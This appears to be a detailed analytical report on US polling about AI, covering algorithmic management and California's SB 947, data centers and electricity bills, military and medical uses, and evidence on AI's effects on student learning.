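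The American answers also varied little. More than three quarters of American managers reported at least ten of the 15 uses, and very few reported fewer than eight. Companies may buy packages that include most of these functions, but some managers may also have said yes to nearly everything on a long list. The US lead over Europe in tools that evaluate workers is probably too large for differences in answering habits alone to explain.

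In their working paper *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025) found that 60% of managers said the software improved their decisions, and that managers often saw an improvement in their own job satisfaction too. But nearly two thirds of managers who used the software had at least one concern about it. The most common concerns were unclear accountability for wrong decisions (28%), being unable to follow the software's logic (27%) and poor protection of workers' health (27%). If managers cannot tell who is responsible for a wrong decision, it's reasonable for workers to worry about that too.

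The survey did not include the workers themselves. In a Finnish survey published by FEPS, a European think tank, fewer than half of respondents were satisfied with how their employer communicated or felt they could influence decisions about the use of algorithms. The researchers concluded that algorithmic management does not have to make workers worse off if employers tell them how they use it.

Experiments could show whether workers' reactions depend on how an employer introduces the software. In *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, Milanez (2025) drew lessons from a laboratory experiment on consulting workers about new technology, but called for studies with more participants, sectors and countries to substantiate the findings. The effect of consultation is also a separate question from whether people mind taking orders from a program.

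To test that directly, researchers could hire people for a few weeks of real work, randomly assign them to a human or an AI supervisor, and count how many quit. The experiment would need about 290 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in the quit rate from 20% to 30%. Unlike a poll, it would measure what people do when refusing costs them a wage. However, everyone in it would have accepted the possibility of an AI supervisor when they signed up, so it could not show how many of the 80% would avoid such jobs altogether.

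### Whether workers think AI is watching them

In an April 2025 Quinnipiac University poll, 21% of employed adults thought their employer was using AI tools to monitor their work activity, while 73% did not. The margin of error for the 21% is about 3.4 points with a design effect of 1.6. Quinnipiac did not repeat the question in March 2026.

White-collar and blue-collar workers were about equally likely to think so (22% and 20%). The share was higher among workers in union households (29%) than among other workers (19%). Unions may make their members more alert to monitoring. But chance could just about explain the gap if only about 150 of the 867 workers lived in union households.

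The 21% looks low compared with the roughly 90% of American managers who told the OECD that their firms had monitoring software. Different definitions could explain most of the gap. The OECD counts software that records when people start and finish work, which few workers would call AI. Its figure also describes firms, and a firm that monitors its drivers may not monitor its accountants. Some workers are probably still mistaken, since employers do not always tell them what their software records. The question measured what workers believed, so it cannot show how many were right.

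### The law in late 2026

California has gone furthest in regulating automated managers, on its second attempt. *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025), nicknamed the "No Robo Bosses Act", would have regulated AI in hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal. The Legislature passed it in September 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. HR Dive reported that Newsom shared the concern about unregulated AI decisions but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that would apply even to businesses using harmless tools.

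State Senator Jerry McNerney, who had introduced the first bill, introduced SB 947 in February 2026. The law firm Crowell & Moring described it as an answer to Governor Newsom's objections. Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027, according to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an entry in its state bill database.

SB 947 prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) explains that the term covers AI as well as statistical modeling and data analytics that only help a person decide, and that the law applies to public and private employers of any size.

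Suppose a warehouse's software rates a packer as too slow and recommends dismissal. If the company relies primarily on that rating, a person must first check it against the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files, the packer's work or witness interviews. If the evidence does not support the rating, the company may not use it to dismiss the packer. If the evidence supports it, the company must tell the packer in writing that it relied primarily on software and that a person reviewed the decision, and name someone to contact. The packer can also ask for a description of the personal data the software used. The human review and the contact person are among the things Quinnipiac's question left out.

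The law has several gaps. An employer who treats the software's rating as one factor among many does not rely on it "primarily" and so avoids the duties to check and notify. It may also be hard to prove how much a rating counted. The penalty is $500 per violation, though the state's Labor Commissioner can also seek remedies such as reinstatement. Union contracts can waive the law under certain conditions.

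Legislators also weakened the bill before passing it. According to CalMatters, an earlier version would have let workers sue their employers and obtain a copy of up to 12 months of their data. It also covered "deactivation", which means cutting someone off from a gig-work app. The final law refers to "employees" instead of "workers", which probably leaves out many people whom apps manage as independent contractors.

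The supervisor Quinnipiac described would remain legal in California. Kobie (2026) pointed out in *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* that Californians may still work for a "robo boss". Employers may not rely solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers, but they may do so to assign everyday tasks and schedules. They may not, however, use software to break labor or civil rights laws, or to predict which workers will exercise their legal rights and punish them for it.

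Newsom signed three related laws the same day, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). If automation is a substantial cause of a mass layoff, SB 951 requires employers to include information about AI in the notice they already give. AB 1883 restricts surveillance that infers workers' emotions or collects data from their nervous systems, and AB 1331 generally prohibits surveillance technology in workplace bathrooms. California's labor federation sponsored both Senate bills, and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed them because of compliance costs and potential penalties.

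According to the lawyers Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, no state besides California bans employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people, though some regulate employers who rely primarily on it. Annette Bernhardt, who studies technology and work at the University of California, Berkeley, told Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, that there were "literally no rules of the road" for electronic monitoring and algorithmic management. That is an exaggeration, since California's rules against discrimination by automated employment tools took effect in October 2025. The OECD more accurately describes American regulation as a patchwork of agency enforcement and state and local rules. For most American workers, protection from an automated supervisor still depends on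 where they live and whether its decisions break a more general law.

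## March 2026: regulation, data centers, military use and health care

In March 2026, 74% of Americans said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and 76% said businesses were not doing enough to be transparent about how they use it. The trend tables of the Quinnipiac University Poll set these answers, and those to a question about who leads AI development, beside the results for 2025:

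| Answer | April 2025 | March 2026 | Change in points | Margin of error for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government not doing enough to regulate AI | 69% | 74% | +5 | ±4.1 |
| Businesses not transparent enough about their use of AI | 73% | 76% | +3 | ±4.0 |
| AI development led by people who do not represent their interests | 37% | 47% | +10 | ±4.5 |
| Led by people who do represent them | 5% | 5% | 0 | ±2.0 |
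| Don't know enough to say | 54% | 46% | −8 | ±4.5 |

As before, the margins assume a design effect of 1.6. The rise on regulation is barely larger than chance would explain, and the rise on transparency could easily be due to chance. The answers about representation clearly changed.

Majorities of both parties wanted more regulation, but Republicans were much more divided. Among Republicans, 59% said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI and 23% said it was, compared with 88% and 6% of Democrats. The share who said it was not doing enough rose most among independents, from 67% to 80%, more than the 8 points or so that chance could produce in a group of about 400.

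Quinnipiac asked only whether the government was doing enough to regulate AI. Anyone who thought it regulated AI too heavily had to say yes or give no answer, so at most 26% of adults can have held that view. Quinnipiac also did not specify which government or which rules. A more balanced wording might have lowered the share who said the government wasn't doing enough, but probably only slightly. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply*, 68% of adults said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI.

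The share of people who felt unrepresented rose because fewer people said they didn't know enough to judge. Among those who took a side, it barely changed, from 88% in 2025 to 90% in 2026. But on the harm-or-good question, opinion worsened even among people who took a side. The share of Democrats who felt unrepresented rose from 37% to 54%, which accounts for much of the overall rise. The 6-point rise among Republicans could be chance.

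In 2025 Brian O'Neill, the Quinnipiac computer scientist, said Americans were uncertain about the motives behind AI development and that the industry needed to show how it would use AI for good. A year later fewer people were uncertain, but the share who felt represented had not grown. Even among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 64% felt unrepresented and 9% felt represented. What they objected to is unclear, because "interests" in the question could mean their wages, politics or privacy.

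### Data centers

In March, 65% of adults opposed building an AI data center in their community and 24% supported it. A majority opposed it in every group for which Quinnipiac published results, including 78% of Democrats, 56% of Republicans and 74% of Gen Z. Support was highest, at 41%, in households with incomes above $200,000. Men were twice as likely as women to support it (32% to 16%).

Interviewers then read each side a list of three possible reasons, and respondents could choose more than one:

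| Reasons of opponents | Share of opponents | Reasons of supporters | Share of supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity costs | 72% | Job creation | 77% |
| Water use | 64% | Increasing tax revenue | 53% |
| Noise | 41% | Potential for a tech hub | 47% |

These shares are probably much higher than they would have been without a list. According to Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise*, only 18% of respondents in a Gallup poll said they opposed data centers because of water use, 18% because of energy consumption and 15% because of higher utility bills. People readily agree with a sensible reason an interviewer suggests, even if they would not have thought of it themselves. Quinnipiac's lists also omitted reasons such as air pollution, the loss of farmland and dislike of AI itself. The table therefore shows which of three suggested reasons people accepted,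 and their main reason may not be among them.

Other polls also found more opposition than support. The Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026) reported that about seven in ten adults were opposed in a Gallup survey in early March, with 48% of all adults strongly opposed. The Annenberg survey found 61% opposed, up 12 points from an implied 49% in February and March. Opposition ranged from 49% to 71% across three surveys taken within about two months of each other.

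Mentioning AI in the question probably accounts for little of that range. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) reports that in an April 2026 test of two wordings, 55% of voters opposed building data centers in the country when the question mentioned AI, compared with 51% when it did not. Opposition to data centers in general had risen from 14% of voters in March 2025.

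### What data centers do to electricity bills

A new data center can raise or lower other customers' electricity bills. Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on power lines and other fixed costs and sells 1 billion kilowatt-hours. Those costs add 10 cents to the price of each kilowatt-hour. If a data center buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours, the same costs add only 8 cents. But if the utility has to spend more than $25 million a year on new equipment to serve the data center, everyone's price goes up unless the data center pays the difference.

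The evidence most favorable to the industry comes from the Electric Power Research Institute, which gets much of its funding from electric utilities. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) estimates that a doubling of data center capacity lowered household electricity prices by about 4% between 2015 and 2024. Companies tend to build where power is already cheap, which could make data centers appear to lower prices. The researchers tried to remove this effect with an instrumental variable, a factor that influences where data centers are built but has no separate effect on electricity prices.

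Two university studies found small increases instead. *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a Harvard and University of Pennsylvania study of 385 data centers and 42 utilities. The study attributes to data centers about 4% of the rise in household prices between 2020 and 2025, or $1.70 a month for a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours, and 15% of the rise for industrial customers. One of the three researchers was an Amazon Scholar until April 2026, though none received research funding from the companies discussed.

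The other study, from MIT, estimated that data centers raised household electricity prices by 2.1% between 2010 and 2024, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). At the average price of July 2026, that would be just under $4 a month for the same household. Across all retail customers, the average increase was 5.6% at investor-owned utilities, while cooperatives showed no increase.

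Opponents can point to a much larger effect in PJM, the wholesale electricity market that covers 13 states and the District of Columbia. PJM pays power plants to be available at peak hours, and customers bear the cost. Garimella (2026) explains in *Are Data Centers Raising New Jersey's Electric Bills?* that the price of this capacity rose from $28.92 to $269.92 per megawatt-day for the year starting in June 2025. Household bills in New Jersey rose 17% to 20%. PJM's independent market monitor attributed 63% of the capacity price increase, or about $9.3 billion across the region, to demand from data centers. If the capacity price caused the entire increase in household bills, data centers added roughly 11% to 13% to those bills.

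E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a consultancy report that the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, paid for, also found that growing demand, mainly from data centers, contributed to the rise in PJM's capacity price.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because most of the low estimates are national averages for years when much of the country had spare capacity, while PJM's auction reflected expected shortages. Garimella found almost no difference in bills between ZIP codes with and without data centers through 2024, but such comparisons can miss costs that spread across a whole market. For example, a data center in Virginia can raise bills in New Jersey.

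Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) modeled this trade between regions in *Processing Power*. They estimate that data centers had raised wholesale electricity prices by 6.9% nationally and 15% in northern Virginia by 2025, and that the national increase will reach 12.3% by 2028. Household bills rise by a smaller percentage because wholesale power is only part of the bill.

By 2025, data centers had probably added at most a few dollars a month to most households' electricity bills, but people in PJM states had good reason to worry about theirs. That worry is a weaker reason to oppose a data center in their own community, because if it is built elsewhere on the same grid, they may pay much of the same increase without receiving the tax revenue.

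Water use is more of a local matter because its importance depends on the local supply. A national total would therefore be of little help in judging whether the 64% of opponents who chose this reason were right about their own area. Garimella notes that closed-loop cooling, which recirculates water, uses as little as a tenth of the water older systems need but requires more electricity. A developer who uses it to address complaints about water therefore adds to the electricity demand that opponents also complain about.

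### Military targets and surveillance

Americans opposed the military's use of AI to select targets by 51% to 36%, but split 45% to 44% on its use in surveillance "for security purposes". These questions were new in 2026, and the answers varied widely by party and generation:

| Group | Selecting targets: support / oppose | Surveillance: support / oppose |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 36% / 51% | 45% / 44% |
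| Republicans | 56% / 27% | 61% / 23% |
| Democrats | 20% / 72% | 30% / 60% |
| Independents | 36% / 56% | 44% / 51% |
| Gen Z | 24% / 69% | 36% / 58% |
| Millennials | 27% / 60% | 44% / 49% |
| Gen X | 42% / 47% | 49% / 37% |
| Baby boomers | 49% / 40% | 53% / 36% |
| Silent Generation | 47% / 32% | 48% / 29% |

The 36-point party gap in support for AI targeting is twice the party gap in support for a local data center. Part of the gap may depend on who commands the military. A Republican was president, and Quinnipiac also asked voters about the war with Iran in the same survey, so some respondents probably had that war in mind. Repeating the targeting question under a Democratic president would show how large that part is.

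O'Neill said the results reflected doubts about AI and "who develops and controls it", and noted that younger generations were the most skeptical. Gen Z does not seem to oppose every use of AI by the authorities. In the 2025 Quinnipiac University Poll, 62% of Gen Z were comfortable with AI helping police identify suspects, compared with 46% of millennials. Gen Z also did not expect more harm from AI in daily life than other adults did. Their objection may be mainly to military power, though the police question came a year earlier and was worded differently.

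The wording may also explain why surveillance was more popular than targeting. The phrase "security purposes" gives a reason for the surveillance, and respondents were not told whether the military would be watching foreign soldiers or Americans. The targeting question does not specify whether an officer would approve each strike, so it covers both a system that suggests targets for human review and one that fires by itself. People might judge the two very differently.

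### Political ads

Views on AI in political ads were less partisan. Among adults, 38% wanted the federal government to completely ban AI-generated images or audio in such ads, 45% wanted it to require disclosure and 11% wanted no regulation. Republicans preferred disclosure to a ban by 51% to 32%, while Democrats were almost evenly divided, with 45% for a ban and 41% for disclosure.

A federal rule had the support of 83% of Republicans and 86% of Democrats. Republicans were much more willing to support one of these specific rules than to say the government was regulating AI too little. Some may dislike regulation in general but accept a rule against an abuse they can picture, especially one that already worried most adults in 2025.

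The ban in the question would cover much more than deception. It would prohibit a campaign from using AI to draw a cartoon of a bridge as well as to fake an opponent's voice. Quinnipiac did not ask about a ban limited to realistic fakes of real people, which might have drawn support from both sides.

### Health care

Americans were evenly divided on AI in health care, with 45% expecting more harm than good and 43% expecting more good than harm. The 2-point difference is well within the gap's margin of error of about 6 points. Men expected more good by 51% to 36%, while women expected more harm by 53% to 35%. In households earning more than $200,000, 66% expected more good, compared with 34% in those earning less than $50,000.

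In 2025, 59% had expected more good and only 24% more harm, but that question was about "medical advances". An advance is an improvement, so the phrase directs attention to new drugs and better diagnoses. "Health care" also includes waiting times, bills, insurers and conversations with doctors. In the same 2025 survey, 71% were uncomfortable with AI screening health insurance claims, so at least 30% of adults must have expected AI to do more good than harm in medical advances while objecting to its use in this part of health care.

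It would therefore be wrong to say that the share of people expecting harm from AI in medicine rose from 24% to 45%. Over the same year, the share expecting harm rose by 10 or 11 points on the two harm-or-good questions whose wording stayed the same. If it rose by about as much for medicine, the new wording accounts for roughly half of the 21-point difference. This is only a guess, because opinion on medicine could have changed by a different amount. A future poll could measure the effect of the wording by using each phrase with half of its sample.

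### Who should read a medical scan

Quinnipiac also asked people to suppose that an AI tool had been "proven" more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. In that case, 81% preferred to rely on both AI and a human, 14% on a human alone and 3% on AI alone. O'Neill called it telling that people wanted a second opinion from a less accurate human, and saw this as a sign of "the lack of trust in AI" throughout the poll.

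But the question's premise compares AI only with a human, not with AI and a human together. Someone who accepts that AI beats a human could still choose the combination because two readers might catch more than one.

Whether a radiologist and an AI together read scans more accurately than the AI alone depends on how they settle disagreements. Suppose the AI reads 950 of 1,000 scans correctly and the radiologist 900, each scan has only two possible readings, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 140 scans, with the AI right on 95 and the radiologist right on 45. If the radiologist has the final word and overrules the AI in a random half of the disagreements, the pair gets 925 scans right, fewer than the AI alone. To do better than the AI, the radiologist must be more than twice as likely to overrule it when it is wrong as when it is right.

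Experiments suggest that people often fail to do this. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on many kinds of task. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. When the AI was more accurate than the human, as in Quinnipiac's question, adding a human tended to reduce accuracy.

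*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which radiologists made similar mistakes. They gave the AI's predictions too little weight and did not account for its partial reliance on the same information they were using. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it was usually best to assign each scan to either a human or the AI. Respondents who chose a combination of the two may have been happy with this arrangement, since dividing the scans is also a way of combining them.

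So O'Neill is probably right that many people were choosing a less accurate reading, at least if the human has the final word, but that doesn't mean they distrusted AI. Most people have no reason to know these results, and with human doctors a second opinion usually seems sensible. The question also didn't mention any cost or delay from adding a second reader. Others may want a person who can explain the result and take responsibility for a mistake, however accurate the software is.

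The March tables give another reason to doubt that distrust explains the 81%. If it did, people who trust AI least should be the most likely to choose the combination. Among people in households earning less than $50,000, 36% hardly ever trusted information from AI, the highest share of any income bracket, but only 72% chose the combination, against at least 85% in every other bracket. They were also more likely to want a human alone (20%, against 10% or less in the other brackets). Graduates trusted AI more than other adults and chose the combination more often (87% against 78%).

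Distrust better explains the 14% who wanted a human alone, since they turned down the more accurate reader altogether. Quinnipiac could find out how many of the 81% shared that distrust by telling a random half of the sample that AI alone had also proved more accurate than AI and a human together. Anyone in that half who still wanted a human involved would be knowingly giving up accuracy.

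## April 2026: AI in college education

Americans expected more harm from AI in education than in health care or their own daily lives. In March 2026, 64% told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would do more harm than good in education, up from 54% in April 2025. The share expecting more good fell from 32% to 27%. The 10-point rise is more than twice its margin of error of 4.5 points, while the 5-point fall is only just outside its margin of 4.2 points. Both margins account for a design effect of 1.6.

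| Group | April 2025: good / harm | March 2026: good / harm | Rise in harm, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gen Z | 31% / 64% | 29% / 68% | 4 |
| Millennials | 34% / 53% | 27% / 66% | 13 |
| Gen X | 34% / 53% | 26% / 67% | 14 |
| Baby boomers | 30% / 51% | 30% / 60% | 9 |
| Household income below $50,000 | 28% / 57% | 26% / 62% | 5 |
| Household income above $200,000 | 44% / 46% | 34% / 62% | 16 |
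| Say they know a great deal about AI | 52% / 40% | 29% / 67% | 27 |

In 2025, Gen Z were about 12 points more likely than older adults to expect AI to do more harm than good in education, a gap larger than its margin of error of about 9 points. They were still fairly hopeful about AI in their daily lives. A year later, millennials and Gen X had caught up. Even the richest households expected more harm than good in education by almost two to one, though they still expected more good than harm in daily life.

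In April 2025 the Quinnipiac University Poll also asked whether people were concerned that AI would diminish the youngest generation's ability to think for themselves. Eighty-three percent were concerned, including 54% who were very concerned. Gen Z were as likely as everyone else to be concerned (83%), but fewer of them were very concerned (44%, compared with 57% to 59% of millennials, Gen X and baby boomers). Because the question asked only about a harm, respondents could not answer that AI might help young people think. A more balanced wording would probably have produced a lower figure.

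### The April survey

On April 22, 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll released its survey of April 9 to 13 on higher education, which included four questions about AI:

| Group | Teaching students to use AI: important / not important | Students will more likely use AI to: learn / avoid learning | AI screening of applications: support / oppose | AI tutoring: support / oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
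| All adults | 74% / 23% | 42% / 47% | 30% / 59% | 44% / 52% |
| Aged 18–34 | 66% / 31% | 35% / 58% | 26% / 66% | 35% / 63% |
| 35–49 | 76% / 24% | 41% / 48% | 34% / 57% | 49% / 48% |
| 50–64 | 83% / 17% | 52% / 43% | 35% / 58% | 46% / 51% |
| 65 and over | 77% / 16% | 48% / 35% | 30% / 52% | 48% / 43% |
| Men | 77% / 21% | 43% / 47% | 35% / 58% | 50% / 47% |
| Women | 73% / 24% | 42% / 47% | 26% / 61% | 38% / 57% |
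| Republicans | 76% / 23% | 47% / 45% | 33% / 54% | 51% / 45% |
| Democrats | 77% / 21% | 45% / 45% | 23% / 67% | 37% / 58% |
| Associate's degree or higher | 81% / 17% | 40% / 51% | 29% / 63% | 44% / 53% |
| No such degree | 70% / 26% | 44% / 45% | 31% / 57% | 44% / 51% |

The margin of error for the gap between two answers is nearly 7 points, so adults were close to evenly split on whether students would use AI to learn or to avoid learning. The 8-point lead against AI tutoring is barely outside that margin, while the opposition to screening is clearly outside it.

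Republicans and Democrats agreed about teaching AI but disagreed sharply about colleges. Among Republicans, 27% said colleges were doing an excellent or good job of educating students, compared with 83% of Democrats and 58% of all adults. Most of the survey's other results were favorable to higher education. Of people with at least an associate's degree, 78% said it had been worth the cost, and 76% of adults said that having international students come to study was good for the country.

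Quinnipiac polling analyst Tim Malloy said Americans preferred "human eyeballs" to "faceless algorithms" for selecting and tutoring students. His description fits opinion on admissions better than opinion on AI tutoring, which 44% supported. Quinnipiac also did not specify in the tutoring question whether AI would replace human tutors or add to them. A respondent who assumed a college would lay off its tutors could oppose AI tutoring but still welcome a chatbot that explains calculus late at night.

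### Why young adults are the most skeptical

Among adults aged 18 to 34, 58% thought students were more likely to use AI to avoid learning, compared with 35% of those aged 65 and over. If the survey reached about 200 people in each group, chance could explain a gap of about 12 points, but not 23. Older people were more likely to have no opinion, but this explains little of the difference. Among those who chose a side, the figures were 62% and 42%.

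Malloy said that the most skeptical age group was also the one most likely to know how AI works in the classroom, which is plausible. *College students, professors are making their own AI rules* (Gaines, 2026), published by NPR, cites a July 2025 poll in which about 85% of undergraduates used AI for coursework and 19% used it to write full essays. If those 19% were spread randomly across classes, a seminar of 15 students would have a 96% chance of including at least one. Students who write their own essays compete with these classmates for grades, so they have good reason to notice. Professors also see the results, and in a summer 2025 survey of more than 3,000 faculty members by the College Board, which runs the SAT, 45% had a negative view of AI in higher education and 34% a positive one.

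But experience as a student cannot be the whole explanation. Many people aged 18 to 34 never went to college, and about half of the age range is old enough to have finished a four-year degree before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Young adults were also less likely to consider teaching AI important, more opposed to AI tutoring and, by a borderline margin, more opposed to AI screening. Seeing classmates cheat would not explain a dislike of screening. A more general wariness of AI in education would explain all four answers and fit Gen Z's early pessimism in the 2025 survey.

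Distrust of colleges is unlikely to be the cause. Of adults aged 18 to 34, 69% said colleges were doing an excellent or good job, a larger share than in any older group, and 67% thought colleges improved students' ability to think independently. People who value what college does for students may be more likely to worry that AI will undermine it.

Older adults may be imagining how they would use AI themselves. A 60-year-old who takes up Spanish for pleasure isn't graded, so gains nothing by having a chatbot do the exercises. Meeting recent graduates at work seems to make little difference to people's opinions. Among workers involved in hiring, 55% thought students would avoid learning, compared with 53% of other workers.

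Quinnipiac did not publish results for students, so readers cannot compare current students with other people of the same age to see how much first-hand experience matters.

### What students say they do

The largest recent survey of students gives a more favorable picture. In October 2025 Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, which funds work on higher education, questioned 3,801 students online. According to Gallup's *AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits*, 57% used AI in their coursework at least weekly and about one in five used it daily, although 53% said their school discouraged or prohibited it. The students came from a panel of volunteers, so the results are less certain to represent all students than a random sample's.

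Among students who used AI at least monthly, 86% said that understanding complex material was a very or extremely important reason for using it, according to Route Fifty's *Surveys highlight AI’s growth, uncertain future in higher education* (2026). For saving time, the figure was 76%, and for getting better grades, 70%. In Gallup's results, 64% used AI daily or weekly for help with coursework they did not understand, and 36% used it that often for writing papers, which could mean anything from fixing an outline to generating the whole text.

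Students may also understate how much work they hand over to AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) compared what undergraduates in an experiment reported with their ChatGPT logs. Only 17% reported asking ChatGPT to draft text, but the logs showed that 29% had. The gap was proportionally smaller for explanations, which 46% reported asking for and 56% had requested.

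The same student can ask a chatbot for an explanation and also have it write a paper. When Contractor and Reyes asked students how AI affects learning, 69% of those who named any effect described both a benefit and a harm. Quinnipiac's question made respondents choose whether AI would do more good or more harm.

### Wanting AI taught while expecting harm

Many people wanted colleges to teach students to use AI but disliked how they expected it to be used there. Since 74% thought teaching it was important and 52% opposed AI tutoring, at least 26% of adults must have held both views. By the same arithmetic, at least 21% must have wanted AI taught but thought students would mainly use it to avoid learning.

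These views are compatible. People who fear harm from AI may have more reason to want courses on it, since a course can teach students to check AI's answers and to recognize when to do the work themselves. People may also think that graduates will need AI at work, whatever it does to their studies. Axios' *College AI use spikes* (2026) reported that the share of job interviews with questions about AI rose from 11.6% to 42.6% in three years, although the survey covered only 483 students at one business school.

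The March question also concerned AI's effect on education at every age, while the April question concerned only what college students should learn. Someone could want to keep chatbots out of elementary schools and still expect an accounting program to teach students to use them. The 74% also includes the 32% who answered only "somewhat important".

Some students also want more AI training. In the Lumina-Gallup survey, 58% said their school provided the right amount and nearly three in ten said it provided too little, according to infoDOCKET's *Most College Students Use AI Even as Institutions Lag on Clear Policies* (2026). The share who wanted more was highest, at 39%, at schools that prohibit AI.

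### Evidence that students use AI to avoid learning

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2025, reports the best-known experiment on this question. Nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classrooms at a high school in Turkey had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in fall 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practiced with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some without AI. All then took an exam without AI.

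During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot earned grades 48% higher than students without AI, but on the exam their grades were 17% lower. If students without AI averaged 60 points out of 100, those who had practiced with the chatbot would have averaged about 50. Students with the hint version did 127% better during practice but scored about the same on the exam as students without AI, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*.

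Students who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Students who tell Gallup that AI helps them understand difficult material may therefore be honestly mistaken.

The experiment covered a few weeks of mathematics at one school and used a 2023 model that made more mistakes than current ones. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar effect in ordinary coursework, using 3.2 million records from 2015 to 2025 from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform owned by McGraw Hill, which employs most of the researchers. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which students have to solve by moving parts of a graph.

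After ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell 27% relative to the time they spent on graph problems. The drop was 31% among high school students and 9% among middle school students, with no measurable change among fifth graders. On college placement tests, students sped up on word problems only when nobody was supervising them.

Their knowledge seems to have suffered too. On supervised placement tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. At that rate, a student who would have answered 80% correctly (odds of 4 to 1) would now answer 75% correctly (3 to 1). FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* described the change as a fall from about 80% to about 60%, but that would reduce the odds by more than 60%. On unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer rose by 85%.

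Pandemic learning loss or weaker teaching would probably have affected graph problems too, so AI is the most likely explanation. However, the researchers could not see whether students were using AI. Their estimate for supervised tests is also based on only 6,698 answers, and the true fall in the odds could be from 2% to 44%.

These results support the fear that some students use AI to avoid learning, but not the claim that most do. The ALEKS study measures time by averaging logarithms, which gives extra weight to very short times. If students pasted one word problem in nine into a chatbot and finished it in 15 seconds instead of four minutes, the measure would fall by about 27%.

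### Evidence that AI can help

College students learned more with AI in the experiment by Contractor and Reyes. In spring 2025, 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half of them, chosen at random, could use AI. Everyone then took a test without it, and those who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 points higher than the others, who averaged 56%. A week later their lead was 3.9 points, just short of statistical significance.

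Researchers usually express such gains in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.25 SD would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. The gains at Middlebury were 0.28 SD at first and 0.21 SD after a week. The average gain across 14 other randomized studies that Contractor and Reyes reviewed was 0.19 SD.

Students who had ChatGPT do the work submitted much better essays in the first session. A week later, without AI, their essays were no better than those of students who had never had it. This fits the results from Turkey, but only about six students had ChatGPT do the work, and they had chosen to use it that way.

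The Middlebury students also had little reason to finish early, and both groups spent about the same time studying. Outside an experiment, students can use AI to save time, as they apparently did on ALEKS. A student who learns more per hour with AI can therefore still end up knowing less if they study for fewer hours. Contractor and Reyes caution that their findings do not mean widespread use of AI will raise learning overall.

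The evidence gives less support to the 52% who opposed AI tutoring, at least when a teacher stays in charge. *Teaching with Gemini*, a report by Google and Fab AI (2026), describes a trial with 1,763 students in 48 seventh- and eighth-grade classrooms in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, half of the classrooms used a tutoring feature of Google's chatbot Gemini in half of their mathematics lessons. Teachers introduced each lesson, had students work with the chatbot in pairs, and then led a discussion.

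Students in these classrooms gained 0.26 SD more than those who had only ordinary lessons. Google has an interest in the result, but an outside company wrote and administered the tests, and the researchers registered their plan in advance. Students who were already good at mathematics gained the most, so the tutoring may widen the gap between strong and weak students. The trial took place where qualified teachers are scarce, so the benefit could be smaller in an American college.

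The latest review of mathematics teaching also suggests that the teacher matters. *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026), which is updated every two months, combined 37 studies with 6,061 participants. In the November version, the average gain was 0.52 SD. It was 0.68 SD where AI supplemented a teacher but 0.09 SD where it replaced one, which is too small to distinguish from no effect. However, only four studies tested replacement, and the average gain was smaller (0.35 SD) in studies that randomly assigned individual students.

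Reviews in this field need particular caution. A widely cited 2025 review reported large benefits from ChatGPT, but the journal retracted it in April 2026 because of discrepancies in the analysis. Successful trials also don't always compare AI with no AI. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a gain of 0.15 SD among 770 high school students, but both groups had an AI tutor. The gain came from choosing the order of practice problems to suit each student.

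### Thinking for themselves

The fear that AI will weaken young people's ability to think for themselves is harder to test. The experiments lasted from an hour to a few months and mostly measured knowledge of a particular subject, while the fear is about habits that form over many years. The closest measure is the second Middlebury essay, in which students analyzed a topic without AI. Those who had been allowed to use AI the week before wrote slightly better essays, though the difference could be due to chance. The ALEKS results are more worrying because they cover almost three years, but they concern only one kind of mathematics problem.

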